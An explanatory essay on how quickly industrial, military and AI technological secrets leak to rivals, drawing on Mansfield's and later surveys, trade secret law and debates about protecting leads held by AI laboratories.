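# How quickly industrial and military technological secrets leak to rivals

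## What it means for a technological secret to leak

A technological secret is knowledge that its holder keeps from others about how to make or do something useful. Examples include the recipe for an alloy and the design of a warhead. The secret leaks when a rival obtains it against the holder's wishes. A leak can be legal, as when a competitor buys a machine and takes it apart, or illegal, as when a spy photographs the drawings.

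Firms and states keep technological secrets to stay ahead of their rivals. When the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms in the mid-1980s how quickly technical information reaches rivals, no one had studied the question systematically. The evidence gathered since then is easy to misread because "lag" can mean three different periods.

### Three lags

The *information lag* is the time between the holder learning something and a rival learning it. *Imitation time* is how long a rival takes to bring out its own version once it starts work. For new products, Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* measures this from the imitator's first applied research to the date the imitation goes on sale. The *capability lag* is the time between the first party achieving a working result and the rival achieving the same result, by whatever route.

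An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Alder, a manufacturer, perfects a process for coating turbine blades. A year later one of its engineers moves to a competitor, Birch, and explains the whole process. Birch's directors take another year to find the money. Then Birch has to build furnaces, find suppliers and work through a great many bad batches, which takes three years more. So:

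capability lag = information lag + delay before work starts + imitation time = 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 years

The secret leaked in one year, but Birch was still five years behind. The time to leak and the time to develop add up to the full lag only because Birch waited for the leak before starting. If Birch had already been working on coatings, the engineer would have arrived mid-project and the gap might have closed much sooner. Birch might even have found its own process within months and never learned Alder's. The capability lag would then have been short, even though the information lag never ended.

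Real data show a similar gap between learning and copying. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed American research executives and found that duplicating a major innovation typically takes one to three years. They compared this with Mansfield's finding that rivals usually know how a new product works within six to twelve months.

Sometimes the copying is the quick part. In 1949 Harshaw Chemical began research on synthetic crystals that detect radiation, and at first it could grow one less than two inches across. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody else had done. Some of its employees later left for a new competitor, Bicron, which started in August 1969 and had a 17-inch crystal of its own by April 1970. Bicron's imitation time was about eight months, against Harshaw's seventeen years. The capability lag was nearer four years,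 and most of it had passed before Bicron existed. (The story comes from *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron*, a US Supreme Court opinion of 1974 that WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes.)

### What there is to hide

"The secret" of a technology is usually several secrets, and they need not leak together.

One kind of secret is the fact that a technology is possible. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists were unsure whether implosion, the method of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives, would work until they tested it in July 1945. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that nobody since has had to wonder. The first public use of a technology reveals this kind of secret, however well its owner guards the drawings.

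A rival's decision to develop a technology is a separate secret from how the technology works. Mansfield timed the two separately and found that rivals learned of development decisions in about 12 to 18 months, and of the detailed workings of a new product or process within about a year. States can stay ignorant of such decisions for longer. According to Dennis, the United States ran its entire bomb programme believing it was racing Germany, but the Germans had decided against a comparable effort at about the time President Roosevelt first approved the American one, in October 1941.

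A secret can also be how a technology works or, beyond that, how to make it reliably. The American government disclosed a good deal about the atomic bomb in the Smyth Report, its official account of 1945. The report gave much detail on producing and assembling the uranium weapon but little on the plutonium one. Dennis counts the chemistry and machining of plutonium among the project's real secrets, and these mostly concern how to make the weapon.

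### Knowledge that does not travel on paper

Know-how of this last sort is often *tacit knowledge*, meaning skill gained by practice that is not, or cannot be, fully written down. The idea comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe it as knowledge "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams".

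Early cyclotrons, machines for accelerating atomic particles, were hard to copy even though nobody kept them secret. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on its invention, but other laboratories often failed to build one without somebody from Berkeley. When Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure the project succeeded.

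Weapons designers had the same trouble within a single country. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, and its designers had access to everything that Los Alamos, the original laboratory, had written down. Their first two tests failed, and after one of them the tower holding the device was still standing. Dennis takes this as evidence for tacit knowledge. It is some evidence, but the Livermore group was trying novel designs and materials rather than copying proven ones, so perhaps an experienced team would have failed too. His figures on training are stronger evidence. The national laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level.

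MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude from such facts that if design work stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and bringing them back would partly require reinventing them.

Tacit knowledge is not a permanent barrier. Equipment can replace it. The polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine to do it. A determined rival can also develop the knowledge itself, as the Soviet Union did after its spies delivered the plans of the American bomb. Dennis judges that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but does not stop it.

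### How secrets get out

The everyday routes are these:

- Staff leave for a rival, or found one, and take what they know with them.
- Suppliers and customers see designs and specifications because they need them, and they may also deal with a competitor; manufacturing American designs offshore, for instance, has brought know-how within reach of foreign rivals, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Crosscutting Themes and Commonalities* (2026).
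- Publications and patents tell attentive readers more than the holder would like.
- Engineers take a product apart, or test it, and work backwards to how it functions, which is called reverse engineering.
- Spies, hackers and bribed insiders steal the information outright.

Secrets can also leak through ordinary conversation. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) asked whether engineers reveal proprietary know-how to colleagues at competing firms, and found that in at least one industry the answer was uniformly yes.

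Levin and colleagues asked their executives to rate ways of learning about a rival's technology, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The averages were:

| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research and development | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Reverse engineering | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Hiring the innovator's research staff | 4.02 | 4.08 |
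| Publications or technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Patent disclosures | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Conversations with the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

Licensing is not a leak, because the holder agrees to it and gets paid. Spying is not among the methods rated, so the ratings don't show how much it matters. The ratings are also executives' impressions, and the averages hide large differences between industries. For example, in one group of 43 industries out of the 130, hiring and conversation both scored well above average as ways to learn about new processes.

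Blocking one way of learning a secret may push rivals towards another. Purdue University's *Reverse Engineering* (2026) summarises research by Jun Oh and Travis Dyer, who found that competitors did more reverse engineering when firms relied more heavily on secrecy. The competitors had little written information to use, so they studied the products instead.

### Leak or independent discovery

A lead can also end without a leak, when a rival works out the technology for itself. The result is much the same for the leader, but the difference matters when measuring how well secrecy works. If we know only that a rival caught up after three years, we can't tell whether it stole the secret or needed those three years to work it out.

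The boundary is also blurry in practice. The executives rated independent research highest as a way of learning about rivals' technology. One told Levin and colleagues that research aimed at finding out what a competitor had done could feed a firm's own research in other directions. Researchers who know that a competitor has succeeded also know that the problem has a solution, which is valuable information even if they do all the remaining work alone.

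### What the law protects

American law treats a secret as a limited kind of property. The U.S. Code's *Sec. 1839* (2021) defines a *trade secret* as business, scientific or technical information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The statute forbids acquiring such information through theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy or espionage. It also forbids a firm to use a secret that it knows, or has reason to know, somebody else obtained in one of these ways.

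Trade secret law expressly allows reverse engineering and independent derivation. This is its main difference from patent law, which binds even an inventor who has never heard of the patent holder. Weber and Lee (2025) write in *Trade Secrets 2025* that misappropriating a trade secret, unlike infringing a patent, is not a "strict liability" offence. In exchange for the stronger right, the patent holder must publish the invention, and the right expires.

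Departing employees are a difficult case because the secrets they know are mixed with their personal skills. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for a large group of western states, distinguishes those skills from facts, which can be trade secrets even if an employee has only memorised them. Harshaw's parent company sued its former employees over 40 claimed secrets. Bicron had already grown its crystal when the trial court barred them from using or disclosing 20 of the secrets until the information became public or they got it from a legitimate source.

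Governments protect their own secrets by classification, though this cannot stop a foreign laboratory from discovering the same physics. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. The order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, so it normally doesn't cover a method that a private company develops for itself. It prohibits classifying basic research that has no clear relation to national security. It also prohibits indefinite classification, though key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for longer than the usual limit of 25 years.

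### The part of a lead that rests on secrecy

Leaders are usually ahead for several reasons. They may have more money, better equipment or more practised staff, which a rival would still lack even if it had all their documents. The *secrecy-based lead* is the part of a capability lag that would disappear if the rival had the leader's secrets.

In the invented example, Birch was five years behind Alder. If Birch had had Alder's process from the first day, it would still have needed a year to find the money and three to build, so secrecy accounted for one year of the five-year lead. Suppose that, had the engineer stayed at Alder, Birch would have needed eight years to catch up through its own research. Secrecy would then have accounted for four years of Alder's lead, and the engineer's departure shortened that lead by three years.

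Such calculations depend on what it means to "have" the secrets. A rival that receives documents gets only the explicit knowledge, while one that hires people who know the secrets, as Bicron did, also gets much of the tacit knowledge and can move much faster. The number of rivals able to use the information also matters. Levin and colleagues found that executives typically thought only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation in their industry.

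The size of the lead that secrecy provides affects whether a firm should spend its next dollar on security or on research, and how much safety a state can gain from a secret. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review argues that national monopolies on technology are increasingly hard to keep, and that measures such as export controls can prolong them but not indefinitely. It also says that the main obstacle for countries seeking nuclear weapons has been obtaining fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, rather than knowledge. This is broadly consistent with Dennis, who claims only that missing know-how slows a programme down. If both are right, the early nuclear powers would have kept much of their lead even if their blueprints had leaked.

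The same review names AI as another field where scale limits the spread, with a few private companies dominating the development of large language models. An AI developer's lead rests partly on *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and partly on *compute*, the computing power used to train and run them. A rival that learned an insight would still need the compute to exploit it. A rival that copied the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, would have the finished product immediately, but not the methods for building its successor. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a directive telling American agencies to guard the most advanced models, and the data centres that power them, from foreign adversaries.

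## Three views of how much time secrecy buys

Guarding AI models from foreign adversaries is worthwhile only if it delays them by a useful amount of time. Some writers think secrets leak so fast that no lead lasts long. Others think a well-guarded secret can protect a lead for long enough to matter. A third group thinks secrecy rarely holds rivals back, because they usually lack the skilled people, factories or computing power to use the secrets anyway. Most writers hold some mix of these views.

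### Secrets leak fast, so leads are short

Economists use a version of this view to explain why the leading economy is not vastly ahead of the next few. Knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, so the country that knows the most should pull further ahead every year. The usual explanation for why this doesn't happen is that knowledge crosses borders, so a country that is behind can copy what the leader had to work out. Economists call this the "advantage of backwardness", after the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron.

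Tom Davidson applies the same reasoning to advanced AI in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Under steady growth, a country that is one year ahead stays ahead by the same percentage. But growth might keep accelerating after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A one-year lead would then become a larger percentage lead each year, and the leader could end up with over 99% of world output. Davidson considers several objections and finds one fairly convincing, that the countries behind might keep up by copying.

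Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects small advantages for a different reason. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises his position. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano expects it to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. He reasons partly that anyone who can build something impressive today could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. If so, a laboratory a few months behind the leader should have something only slightly worse.

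This claim is about how much a short lead is worth, and it could be true even if nothing ever leaked. It is also weaker for technologies that work only above some threshold. For example, a nuclear reactor slightly too small to sustain a chain reaction produces almost no power.

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) presents the purest form of the idea that rivals can copy whatever works. The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and an extra stone never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere, then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

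Christiano's version concerns people competing with an unaligned AI, meaning one whose aims conflict with theirs. He assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much. He meant this as a premise for other arguments, and "stealing" does not mean theft. But if something similar held between rival firms or states, none of them could stay ahead for long just by knowing a better way to do things, and any lasting advantage would have to come from starting with more resources.

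Secrecy weakens the assumption because a strategy can exist without the rival knowing what it is. In Hex, the proof shows that the first player has a winning strategy but doesn't reveal it, even though both players can see the whole board. A firm whose competitor hides its methods is worse off than a Hex player. Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, raised the related problem that people may fail to "steal" a complex or subtle strategy because they cannot understand it. A rival that has never seen the strategy faces much the same problem.

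A hypothetical example shows how much the delay matters. Two firms of equal size are growing at 10% a year when one discovers a method that lets it grow at 20%. If the method leaks after a year, the discoverer is 9% larger than its rival and stays 9% larger, since both then grow at 20%. If it leaks after five years, the discoverer is 55% larger. The strategy-stealing assumption describes the case in which the rival copies the method at once.

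In *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* (2023), Schneider and Mittelsteadt argue on practical grounds that rivals will copy AI advances quickly. Researchers can move to Chinese firms that offer salaries in the millions, and spies have strong reasons to target the leading laboratories. Schneider and Mittelsteadt quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on what would happen if a state made stealing his company's model weights its top priority: "They would succeed." They also expect open-source developers, who publish their work for anyone to use, to compete with the best private laboratories. They conclude that any lead in algorithms would be "fleeting at best".

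The open-source part of this argument does not depend on leaks, because rivals can use published methods without stealing them. If the leading laboratories stop publishing, rivals can learn their new methods only through job changes and espionage.

### Secrecy can protect a lead long enough to matter

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for secrecy in AI in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought the leading laboratories had already stopped publishing, and that this changed what was at stake.

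Aschenbrenner was as gloomy about security at the time as anyone who thinks secrets can't last. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that a spy could learn a good deal at San Francisco parties or by looking through office windows. The chapter quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. But Aschenbrenner also wrote, "I think these secrets are defensible."

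His reason was that while many employees may know the general idea of a breakthrough, perhaps only dozens at a given laboratory need to know how to implement it. The laboratory can vet and monitor those people and keep the details from everyone else, a practice known as *compartmentalisation*.

Aschenbrenner's example was quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, which trade using mathematical models. Several people had told him that they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet these firms keep their edge. This is an anecdote, and trading firms mainly face competitors, not intelligence agencies. Aschenbrenner accepted that private measures would not stop a determined Chinese effort. Stopping one would take government help, security clearances and data centres cut off from outside networks.

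Why go to such lengths? Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms were raising the efficiency of compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. The gains multiply:

2 years of withheld progress ≈ 10 times the compute
4 years of withheld progress ≈ 100 times the compute

Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, an advantage he estimated was worth having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He guessed that American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, had roughly tripled the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories. By these estimates, one year of leaked algorithmic progress would cancel the effect of the controls.

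He also argued that some secrets have no substitute. AI developers were running short of text to train on, and once they ran out, a bigger computer would not produce a better model. A rival without the new methods for getting past this "data wall" would be stuck, however many chips it had.

The lead was meant to leave time for safety. In another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagined developers delaying for six months during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, to check that their systems were under control. A country with a two-year lead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind.

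Aschenbrenner answered the complaint that security slows research by arguing that it is better to progress at 90% speed and keep the results as a national advantage than to have everything stolen. This compares near-perfect secrecy with instant and total theft, but most real choices lie between the two. A laboratory that works at 90% speed for two years loses about 2.4 months of progress, so the security measures extend its lead only if they set the rival back by more than that.

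*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, judges them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls since 2024 do not fit the security response he expected. This is evidence against his ability to predict what governments will do, but it doesn't show whether strict secrecy would work if someone tried it.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition between the United States and China, makes a more recent case for a protected lead. Anthropic believes American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In that scenario, China would not match an American breakthrough of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the essay's other scenario, in which governments fail to act, Chinese models are only a few months behind.

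The difference comes from two sets of measures. One would close loopholes in the export controls, such as smuggling and the use of American chips in data centres outside China. The other would stop Chinese laboratories from *distilling* American models, or training their own models on the American models' outputs. Anthropic describes laboratories opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these outputs, and calls the practice industrial espionage.

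Stopping distillation stops a leak, so to this extent Anthropic agrees with Aschenbrenner that plugging leaks can preserve a lead. But the essay does not argue, as he does, for secrecy inside the laboratories, and it treats chips as the main thing to protect. It also gives a single figure for both sets of measures together, so readers cannot tell how much of the 12 to 24 months would come from secrecy. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both sets of measures, which would hold back its competitors.

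A firm can sell a product while keeping the technology behind it secret. Google has earned money from its search engine for decades without publishing exactly how it ranks pages. A firm that keeps its product off the market loses revenue, and may fall behind competitors that sell theirs and reinvest the money. An AI company can likewise sell access to a model and keep the weights and training methods secret, although rivals may still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs.

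### Secrets matter less than the means to use them

The third camp can accept that secrets leak quickly and still expect some leads to last, because turning a leaked secret into a working product also requires things that nobody can photograph or email.

One of these is tacit knowledge, like the skill that cyclotron builders often had to bring in from Berkeley. Another is an industrial base, the factories, suppliers and trained workers that a complicated product depends on. Schneider and Mittelsteadt point out that China has struggled to turn blueprints into a commercial jet, despite generous state support. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli make a similar case about modern weapons.

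A country that is good at applying inventions can do better than the country that produces them. In the late 19th century Germany was ahead of the United States in invention. According to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Schneider and Mittelsteadt cite, America overcame this by training more chemical engineers, who applied European breakthroughs across different industries. American firms could easily learn of the discoveries, but how much they could use them depended on the supply of engineers. Schneider and Mittelsteadt conclude that governments should worry less about staying ahead at the frontier and more about spreading AI through schools, firms and public offices.

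However, they think AI algorithms are easier to copy than jets. Training a leading model involves some "secret sauce", but they regard cutting-edge manufacturing as much harder to master than software. Chinese programmers have competed with the best in the world in fields where they could build directly on foreign work. If this is right, a shortage of tacit knowledge will not delay a rival in AI for long, and the argument must rest mostly on compute.

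Anthropic argues that talent, data and algorithms all matter, but that each is "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". China has spent heavily on its chip industry for years, yet its manufacturers still lack the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese technology company Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

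Compute also helps developers discover new algorithms by letting them run more experiments. On this view, a rival that stole every current secret but had few chips would soon fall behind again, because the leader would keep finding new methods faster.

Aschenbrenner expected China to manufacture adequate chips in large numbers, and thought it might build power stations faster than the United States could. *Situational Awareness* says China's path to competing was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". If so, secrets would matter a great deal, because they would be the main thing China lacked.

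The three views disagree mostly about how well the rival can use what it steals. The value of a stolen method depends on whether the country has everything else it needs to use it. Stolen model weights, likewise, need compute to run. But they may be worth more than a stolen finished product, because the thief could use a model that can do AI research to help build the next one.

### Where the views part

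Schneider and Mittelsteadt expect knowledge to reach rivals quickly whatever its holder does, while Aschenbrenner thought it could take years under strict security. Evidence that secrets leak quickly would support Schneider and Mittelsteadt, but it would not weaken the case of those who stress factories and compute, because their case does not depend on keeping the knowledge secret.

If rivals that obtain a secret catch up much sooner than similar rivals that do not, secrets matter more than this camp thinks. This is hard to test, because the rivals that obtained the secret might have discovered it themselves anyway.

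Another question is whether tighter secrecy slows leaks. Aschenbrenner and Andreessen both thought that AI laboratories were leaking badly in 2024, so those leaks can't show which of them was right about whether better security would help. That requires evidence from holders who guarded their secrets more closely than others did, including what they spent or gave up to do so.

Finally, leaks may or may not speed up when progress does. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considers AI that transforms the world 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution did. If progress became ten times as fast but a secret still took a year to leak, the leader would be ahead by what used to be ten years of progress. If leaks also became ten times as fast, the secret would leak in about five weeks, and the leader's advantage would be no greater than before.

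AI may or may not make secrets leak faster. Spies take years to gain trust, and employees change jobs at a human pace. If AI systems replaced most researchers, fewer people would know the secrets at all. But new products would reach customers sooner, and rivals could use their own AI to take them apart. How much that helped would depend on how good the rivals' AI was, and so on how far behind they already were.

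## How soon rival firms learn of an innovation and how soon they copy it

Any claim that AI will make secrets leak faster or slower needs a baseline. The best figures come from manufacturing, where economists have asked firms how soon rivals learned of their innovations and how long the rivals then took to copy them. Mansfield led the two best-known studies, one on imitation (1981) and one on leaks (1985).

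### When rivals find out

The leak study surveyed a random sample of 100 firms that did a great deal of research, spread over thirteen manufacturing industries. On average, the firms said that rivals learned of a development decision after about 12 to 18 months, and learned the details of how the finished innovation worked after about a year.

The time rivals take to learn of the decision is counted from when the firm chooses to go ahead, and the time they take to learn the details is counted from when the new product or process exists. If a firm needs four years to get from decision to product, its rivals will typically know about the decision for at least the last two and a half years. They won't know how the product works during that time, and for much of it the firm's own engineers won't fully know either.

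Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, put very similar questions to companies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Their data come from a 2014 survey and cover 423 firms that did research. Of these, 65% said that news of an important research decision had at some point leaked to competitors, and 46% said that somebody had copied their products or processes in the previous ten years. Far fewer could say how long it took:

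| Time taken | Leak of a research decision | Imitation after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 10% | 11% |
| 6 to 12 months | 32% | 14% |
| 12 to 18 months | 28% | 31% |
| 18 months or more | 30% | 43% |
| Average | 14.9 months | 19.0 months |
| Firms answering | 82 | 97 |

(The paper's text says that 67% of firms saw an imitation within 18 months of launch, but its own counts come to 57%.)

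The average for leaks falls in the middle of Mansfield's range, three decades later and on another continent. The match may be partly luck. His firms were among the leading American spenders on research, while the average Flemish firm had 46 employees, and more than a third of the sample worked in construction or in software, telecommunications and related services. Small firms might attract less attention from competitors, which would slow leaks, and the internet might have sped them up by about as much. In the Flemish sample, though, larger firms were no more likely than small ones to report a leak.

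The Flemish average also leaves out every firm that never had a leak. If the 82 firms that gave a time are typical of all those that had one, the share of all firms whose news had leaked within 18 months is:

65% × (57 ÷ 82) ≈ 45%

Even after a year and a half, fewer than half of the firms had experienced a leak. The rate for a single decision is probably even lower, because the survey asked whether a leak had *ever* happened. A firm that had made twenty important decisions and leaked one would still count as having a leak.

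There are also errors in the other direction, because a firm often discovers a leak only when a competitor acts on it, and so misses some leaks and dates others too late. When Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen tested their questions in interviews, managers found it easy to say whether a leak had occurred but hard to say even roughly how long it had taken. Mansfield's managers presumably had the same trouble, so his averages are best read as "one or two years" rather than as accurate to the nearest month.

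Flemish firms that reported a leak of this kind were about 17 percentage points more likely to report an imitation than otherwise similar firms. That alone is weak evidence that leaks lead to copying, because rivals are more likely both to seek information about a valuable invention and to copy it. To address this, Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen used only the part of the leak risk that they could predict from how common leaks were in the firm's line of business and how many outside consultants worked on its premises. The link remained, and in one version of the estimate it grew to 31 points.

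This method works only if the two facts affect copying through leaks alone. That is plausible for the consultants, since their contracts may stop them from copying the product themselves. It is less plausible for the industry figure, because products may also be easy to copy in industries where news travels freely.

### Why processes are harder to follow

A competitor can buy a new product, but it usually has to get inside the factory to see a new process. The economists Richard Nelson, Merton Peck and Edward Kalachek stressed in 1967 that firms can often keep a process secret, but R. C. O. Matthews suggested that innovators might keep less of the benefit from new processes than from new products. Mansfield reports both views in *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change* and adds that only one systematic study had tested ideas of this sort. That study had data on about 20 innovations,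 which is too few to settle the matter.

Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, describes how seven large American chemical companies expected to exploit new technology abroad in its first five years. For entirely new products, they planned to use a foreign subsidiary in 72% of projects and to export in only 4%. For entirely new processes, they planned to use a subsidiary in 17% and to export in 83%. The companies were willing to make new products overseas, but they preferred to keep new processes at home and export the resulting goods.

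Their reason was that once a technology goes abroad, illegal imitation by foreign firms is much harder to detect for a process than for a product. A firm that can't see a competitor using its process also can't report the leak, so a survey of innovators could find that processes leak slowly even if they leak as fast as anything else.

Interviews about particular secrets give a better idea of how they spread. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) studied eleven American "minimills", which make steel by melting scrap in electric furnaces. Many of their products were commodities, so a cheaper way of making them was worth a lot. Yet ten of the eleven routinely swapped process know-how with other companies, sometimes direct rivals. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

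When a competitor called with a question, an engineer would keep back the answer if it was vital to the firm's position, but would help if it was merely useful and the caller seemed likely to be able to return the favour. Because senior managers knew about this and approved, much of it was trade rather than leakage.

Sharing know-how with rivals could easily become leakage. One company had worked out how to roll a steel shape that no other minimill could make, and was earning an extra $140 a ton from it. For comparison, making a ton of ordinary wire rod at a minimill in 1981 cost about $284 in total. The company was generally open with outsiders, but it kept this method secret for several years. Then its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting. The sales department was furious because it thought they had given the extra money away.

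von Hippel calls this a minor innovation. It still stayed secret for far longer than the average of a year, and then one conversation ended it. An average of many such cases says little about when any given secret will go.

The minimills found it hardest to hide anything a visitor could see. Equipment suppliers who came to sell, repair or advise quickly noticed modified machines and told the rest of the industry. Customers who asked for tours to check on quality noticed changes too. Quanex, the only company in the study that did not trade know-how, allowed no plant visits and felt that this protected it.

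Quanex, which made speciality steels, said that secrecy was normal among its competitors. In von Hippel's pilot interviews, know-how trading seemed widespread among aerospace firms but rare or absent among producers of klenow, a biological enzyme. He also cites a study by Thomas Allen and colleagues of 102 firms in Ireland, Spain and Mexico. About 23% of the important information behind each firm's most significant recent change came from personal contact with apparent competitors. Some managers had met a foreign firm at a trade show and accepted an invitation to visit its plant.

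### What copying costs

A rival that knows how a product works still has to make its own version. In the 1981 study, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner measured the time and money needed to copy, by legal means, 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the researchers relied on detailed estimates from the innovating firm, which may have overrated its own product.

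They counted everything an imitator had to pay for before it could sell its product: research, product specifications, a prototype or pilot plant, buildings and equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing. If the innovator had a patent, they included the cost of inventing a way around it. On average, the imitator spent 65% as much as the innovator and took 70% as long.

Few products were close to the average. For about half of them, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. For about half, copying took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator had taken. According to Mansfield, much of the variation in cost depended on the share of the innovator's spending that went to research, presumably because an imitator can skip some of the research but has to build its own factory. Whether the product was a drug that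 needed regulatory approval also mattered.

For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, even though the copies were no better than the originals. In many of these cases, the innovator knew more about the field because of its long experience with related products and processes. Mansfield notes that patents do not reveal this know-how and that rivals cannot easily get it, at least for a while. Some of it is tacit knowledge, and some is technical information that a firm could write down but has no reason to share. Nylon seems to have been an extreme example. Mansfield says that Du Pont's product would have been extremely difficult to imitate legally.

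The imitators behind the 70% figure worked by legal means. They saved 30% of the innovator's time by examining the finished product and using whatever else they could properly find out, but they did not have the innovator's files or, in most cases, its staff. A rival with the innovator's secrets might save a great deal more. Bicron, which employed former Harshaw staff, needed only a small fraction of the time that Harshaw had taken.

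Firms have reasons to invent even if others can copy a product for two-thirds of the cost. Mansfield found that innovators mostly expected to profit even if competitors appeared within a few years. In some cases they also had a well-known brand or some other advantage that deterred competitors. Levin and colleagues cite studies of the aircraft and semiconductor industries in which firms profited from their inventions mainly by being first and by steadily improving production. Both advantages remain after the secret gets out, though they depend on the firm having had some time alone in the market.

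### Patents compared with secrecy

Patents, the usual alternative to secrecy, often did little to delay copying. Rivals had imitated 60% of the successful patented products in Mansfield's sample within four years of launch. The firms thought that patents had delayed competitors by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, but by four years or more for about 15%.

The effect of patents on the cost of copying was just as uneven. Of the 33 products for which Mansfield gives estimates, patents raised the cost by less than 20% for 23 and at least doubled it for six. The effect was largest in the drug industry, where the typical increase was about 30%, compared with about 10% in chemicals and 7% in electronics and machinery. Without a patent, a competitor could often find out what was in a new drug quickly and cheaply, and start making it.

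For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying quicker and cheaper, because it would have forced the innovators to disclose some of the essential information they were keeping secret. All 48 products were sold or meant for sale, so rivals could buy them and take them apart. A study of processes might well have found more cases in which secrecy was the better choice.

Patents seem to have helped the firms in Flanders more. A firm with as many patents for its size as the average patent holder was about 10 percentage points less likely to report imitation than a firm with none. Because a patent makes public what a firm has been working on, Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen also tested whether patents cause leaks, and found no significant effect. But their question was about leaks of research decisions, most of which a firm makes long before it has anything to patent, so competitors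 may still learn something from reading patents.

### When the rival starts work

The same leak times can produce very different leads, depending on when the rival starts copying. Suppose a firm begins research in year 0, decides in year 1 to develop a product and launches it in year 5. Suppose also that copying takes 3.5 years, 70% as long as inventing did.

A quick rival hears about the decision 12 to 18 months after the firm makes it, and starts work at once:

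1 + (1 to 1.5) + 3.5 = year 5.5 to 6

A cautious rival waits until it knows in detail how the product works, about a year after launch:

5 + 1 + 3.5 = year 9.5

The innovator leads the quick rival by six months to a year and the cautious one by four and a half years, although its secrets leak to both at the same speed.

The calculation is too favorable to the quick rival. In year 2 the rival learns that the innovator is developing something, but it has no finished product to study until year 5, so it may have to do most of the inventing itself. If it needs five years, as the innovator did, it launches in year 7 to 7.5, which is 2 to 2.5 years after the innovator. It also takes a larger risk than the cautious rival, because in year 2 nobody knows whether the product will work or sell.

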